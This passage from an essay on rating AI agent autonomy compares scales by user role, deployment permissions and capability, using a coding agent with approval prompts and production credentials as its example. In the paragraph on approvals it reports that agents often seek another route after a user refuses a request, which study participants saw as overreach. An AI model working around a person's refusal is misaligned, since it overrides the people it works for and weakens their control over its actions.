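Technical names and level numbers are also usable only with the scale they came from. A "router" is the second-lowest of the five program-control levels, but Level 3 on a six-level scale from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Cihon and colleagues print LangChain's scale beside one in which Level 3 means that a human could veto an action but doesn't, and another in which it means that a system can do tasks that take a person up to a few hours.

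### Matching the unit to the purpose

The table of changes can help people choose a unit, because a useful level should change when something relevant to the decision changes and stay the same otherwise.

| Purpose | Most useful unit and criterion | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an interface | Each mode of the agent, by user role | The possible damage, and whether users pay attention |
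| Approving an installation | One deployment, by ability and permission | Whether users pay attention |
| Comparing products | The product, with a range and its default mode | Customers' own settings and credentials |
| Tracking the field | The AI system, by capability | How people choose to use it |

**Designing an interface.** A designer needs to know what the user will have to do. The user-role level changes when the user no longer has to approve actions, but not when a stronger model is used with the same approval mechanism, so the designer can plan the controls before anyone has chosen a model. The level also stays the same when the agent gets production credentials, although the interface should change then, because deleting a live customer database shouldn't produce the same prompt as deleting a temporary file in a container. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that vendors show in the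 prompt whether the user could recover from the action.

The level also specifies little about the form of an approval. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let a user permit a single action or grant permission that lasts for a session or longer. A programmer who chooses the longer permission for test commands becomes an observer for those commands and remains an approver for the rest. Refusals also need some design, because agents usually look for another route when a user denies a request, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes saw this as overreach. If the programmer objects to the agent's goal, refusing one command won't make that clear. A box for explaining her refusal would help, and if the agent had to revise its plan in response, her role would move towards that of a consultant.

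**Approving an installation.** Somebody deciding whether to allow this installation needs a rating that changes when the agent is given production credentials, which suggests rating the deployment. A certificate would also change then, but it lapses when the agent gets a better model, even if the approval button stays the same. Zheng and colleagues separate these cases better by using two levels, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows.

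On their scales, the original coding agent could be rated C3, because it completes tasks that people define, and could run at A3. An A3 agent works under supervision, and its actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the harm. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible, since the repository stores earlier versions of the code. The agent could therefore stay at A3 if the company turned on automatic approval inside the container, provided that the work is recoverable and somebody still supervises it. If the company instead added production credentials, the programmer would have to approve every command for the agent to stay at A3.

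The company couldn't do both and stay at A3. An agent that can change the live service irreversibly without approval is at A4 or above, and a C3 agent may not go higher than A3. Installing the stronger model might raise the capability level to C4, which would permit A4 but not require it. A reviewer who considered each change separately could approve all of them and miss their combined effect, which is a good reason to rate the deployment as it will run.

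A buyer comparing products needs a level that applies to other customers too, so the rating of one programmer's installation isn't much use. Listing each product's range of user roles and marking the default shows what the buyer can choose and what will happen if nobody changes the settings. The program-control level is more stable, but it is the same for nearly every coding agent.

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agent platforms, rates eight platforms on six axes, including security, how an agent connects to tools, where it runs, and its autonomy and human control. Some platforms need a range on an axis because customers can configure them differently. *ASTELD* requires each axis to separate at least two of the platforms being compared, a test that program control would fail if the platforms were all ordinary coding agents. Separate axes can show a buyer that two products with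 the same approval settings run in very different places, which a single autonomy level would hide.

The capability rating is the most useful one for tracking AI progress, because it rises with a stronger model and doesn't depend on one programmer's settings. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal or social obstacles to deployment could otherwise make a system look less advanced than it is. They also recommend that developers publish a model's different performance levels in its documentation, so that readers can see its strengths and weaknesses.

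A capability rating doesn't reflect changes in what people allow agents to do. If a million programmers switched on automatic approval, the amount of unsupervised work would rise sharply, but no capability level would change. Tracking autonomy in the sense of unsupervised work also requires records of how people use agents.

### One level or several

Choosing a single unit and keeping to it lets people compare the results. If one vendor rates its product, another its safest installation and a third its model, their ratings can't be ranked. An imperfect unit that everyone uses may be more helpful than a precise one that each company applies in its own way.

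Zheng and colleagues recommend a small number of levels with clear meanings and an intuitive order, because lawyers, risk officers and engineers often assess an agent together and may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. They also want levels to depend on observable behaviour and authority instead of software details that will soon be out of date.

Yet they use two levels, which adds only modest complexity. Five capability levels and five allowed levels would give 25 combinations, but an agent's allowed level can't exceed its capability level, which leaves 15. The five attributes in code inspection, with three grades each, give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A review board could learn the 15 in an afternoon, but would probably treat the 243 as a list of separate warnings.

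A single number can also summarise several ratings, like the risk tier in the scheme that Liu and colleagues based partly on the five user roles. A tier is convenient for deciding who must sign off on an agent. But the programmer can't tell from it what she will have to do, and two agents can be in the same tier for unrelated reasons, so the company would need to keep the separate ratings too.

One unit is therefore enough when everyone has the same decision to make. A company that only wants to rank its installations for review can use allowed levels throughout. When the programmer, the security team and the buyer all use the same description, it should give at least the user's role and the limits of the deployment. For the coding agent, that could be "Level 4 by user role, approval for every command, in a container with internet access, no production credentials". This is longer than a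 number, but readers could see that it was wrong if the agent's commands were approved automatically or it was given production credentials. If readers also need to know how good the agent is, the company can add the agent's capability level and the tests used to determine it.
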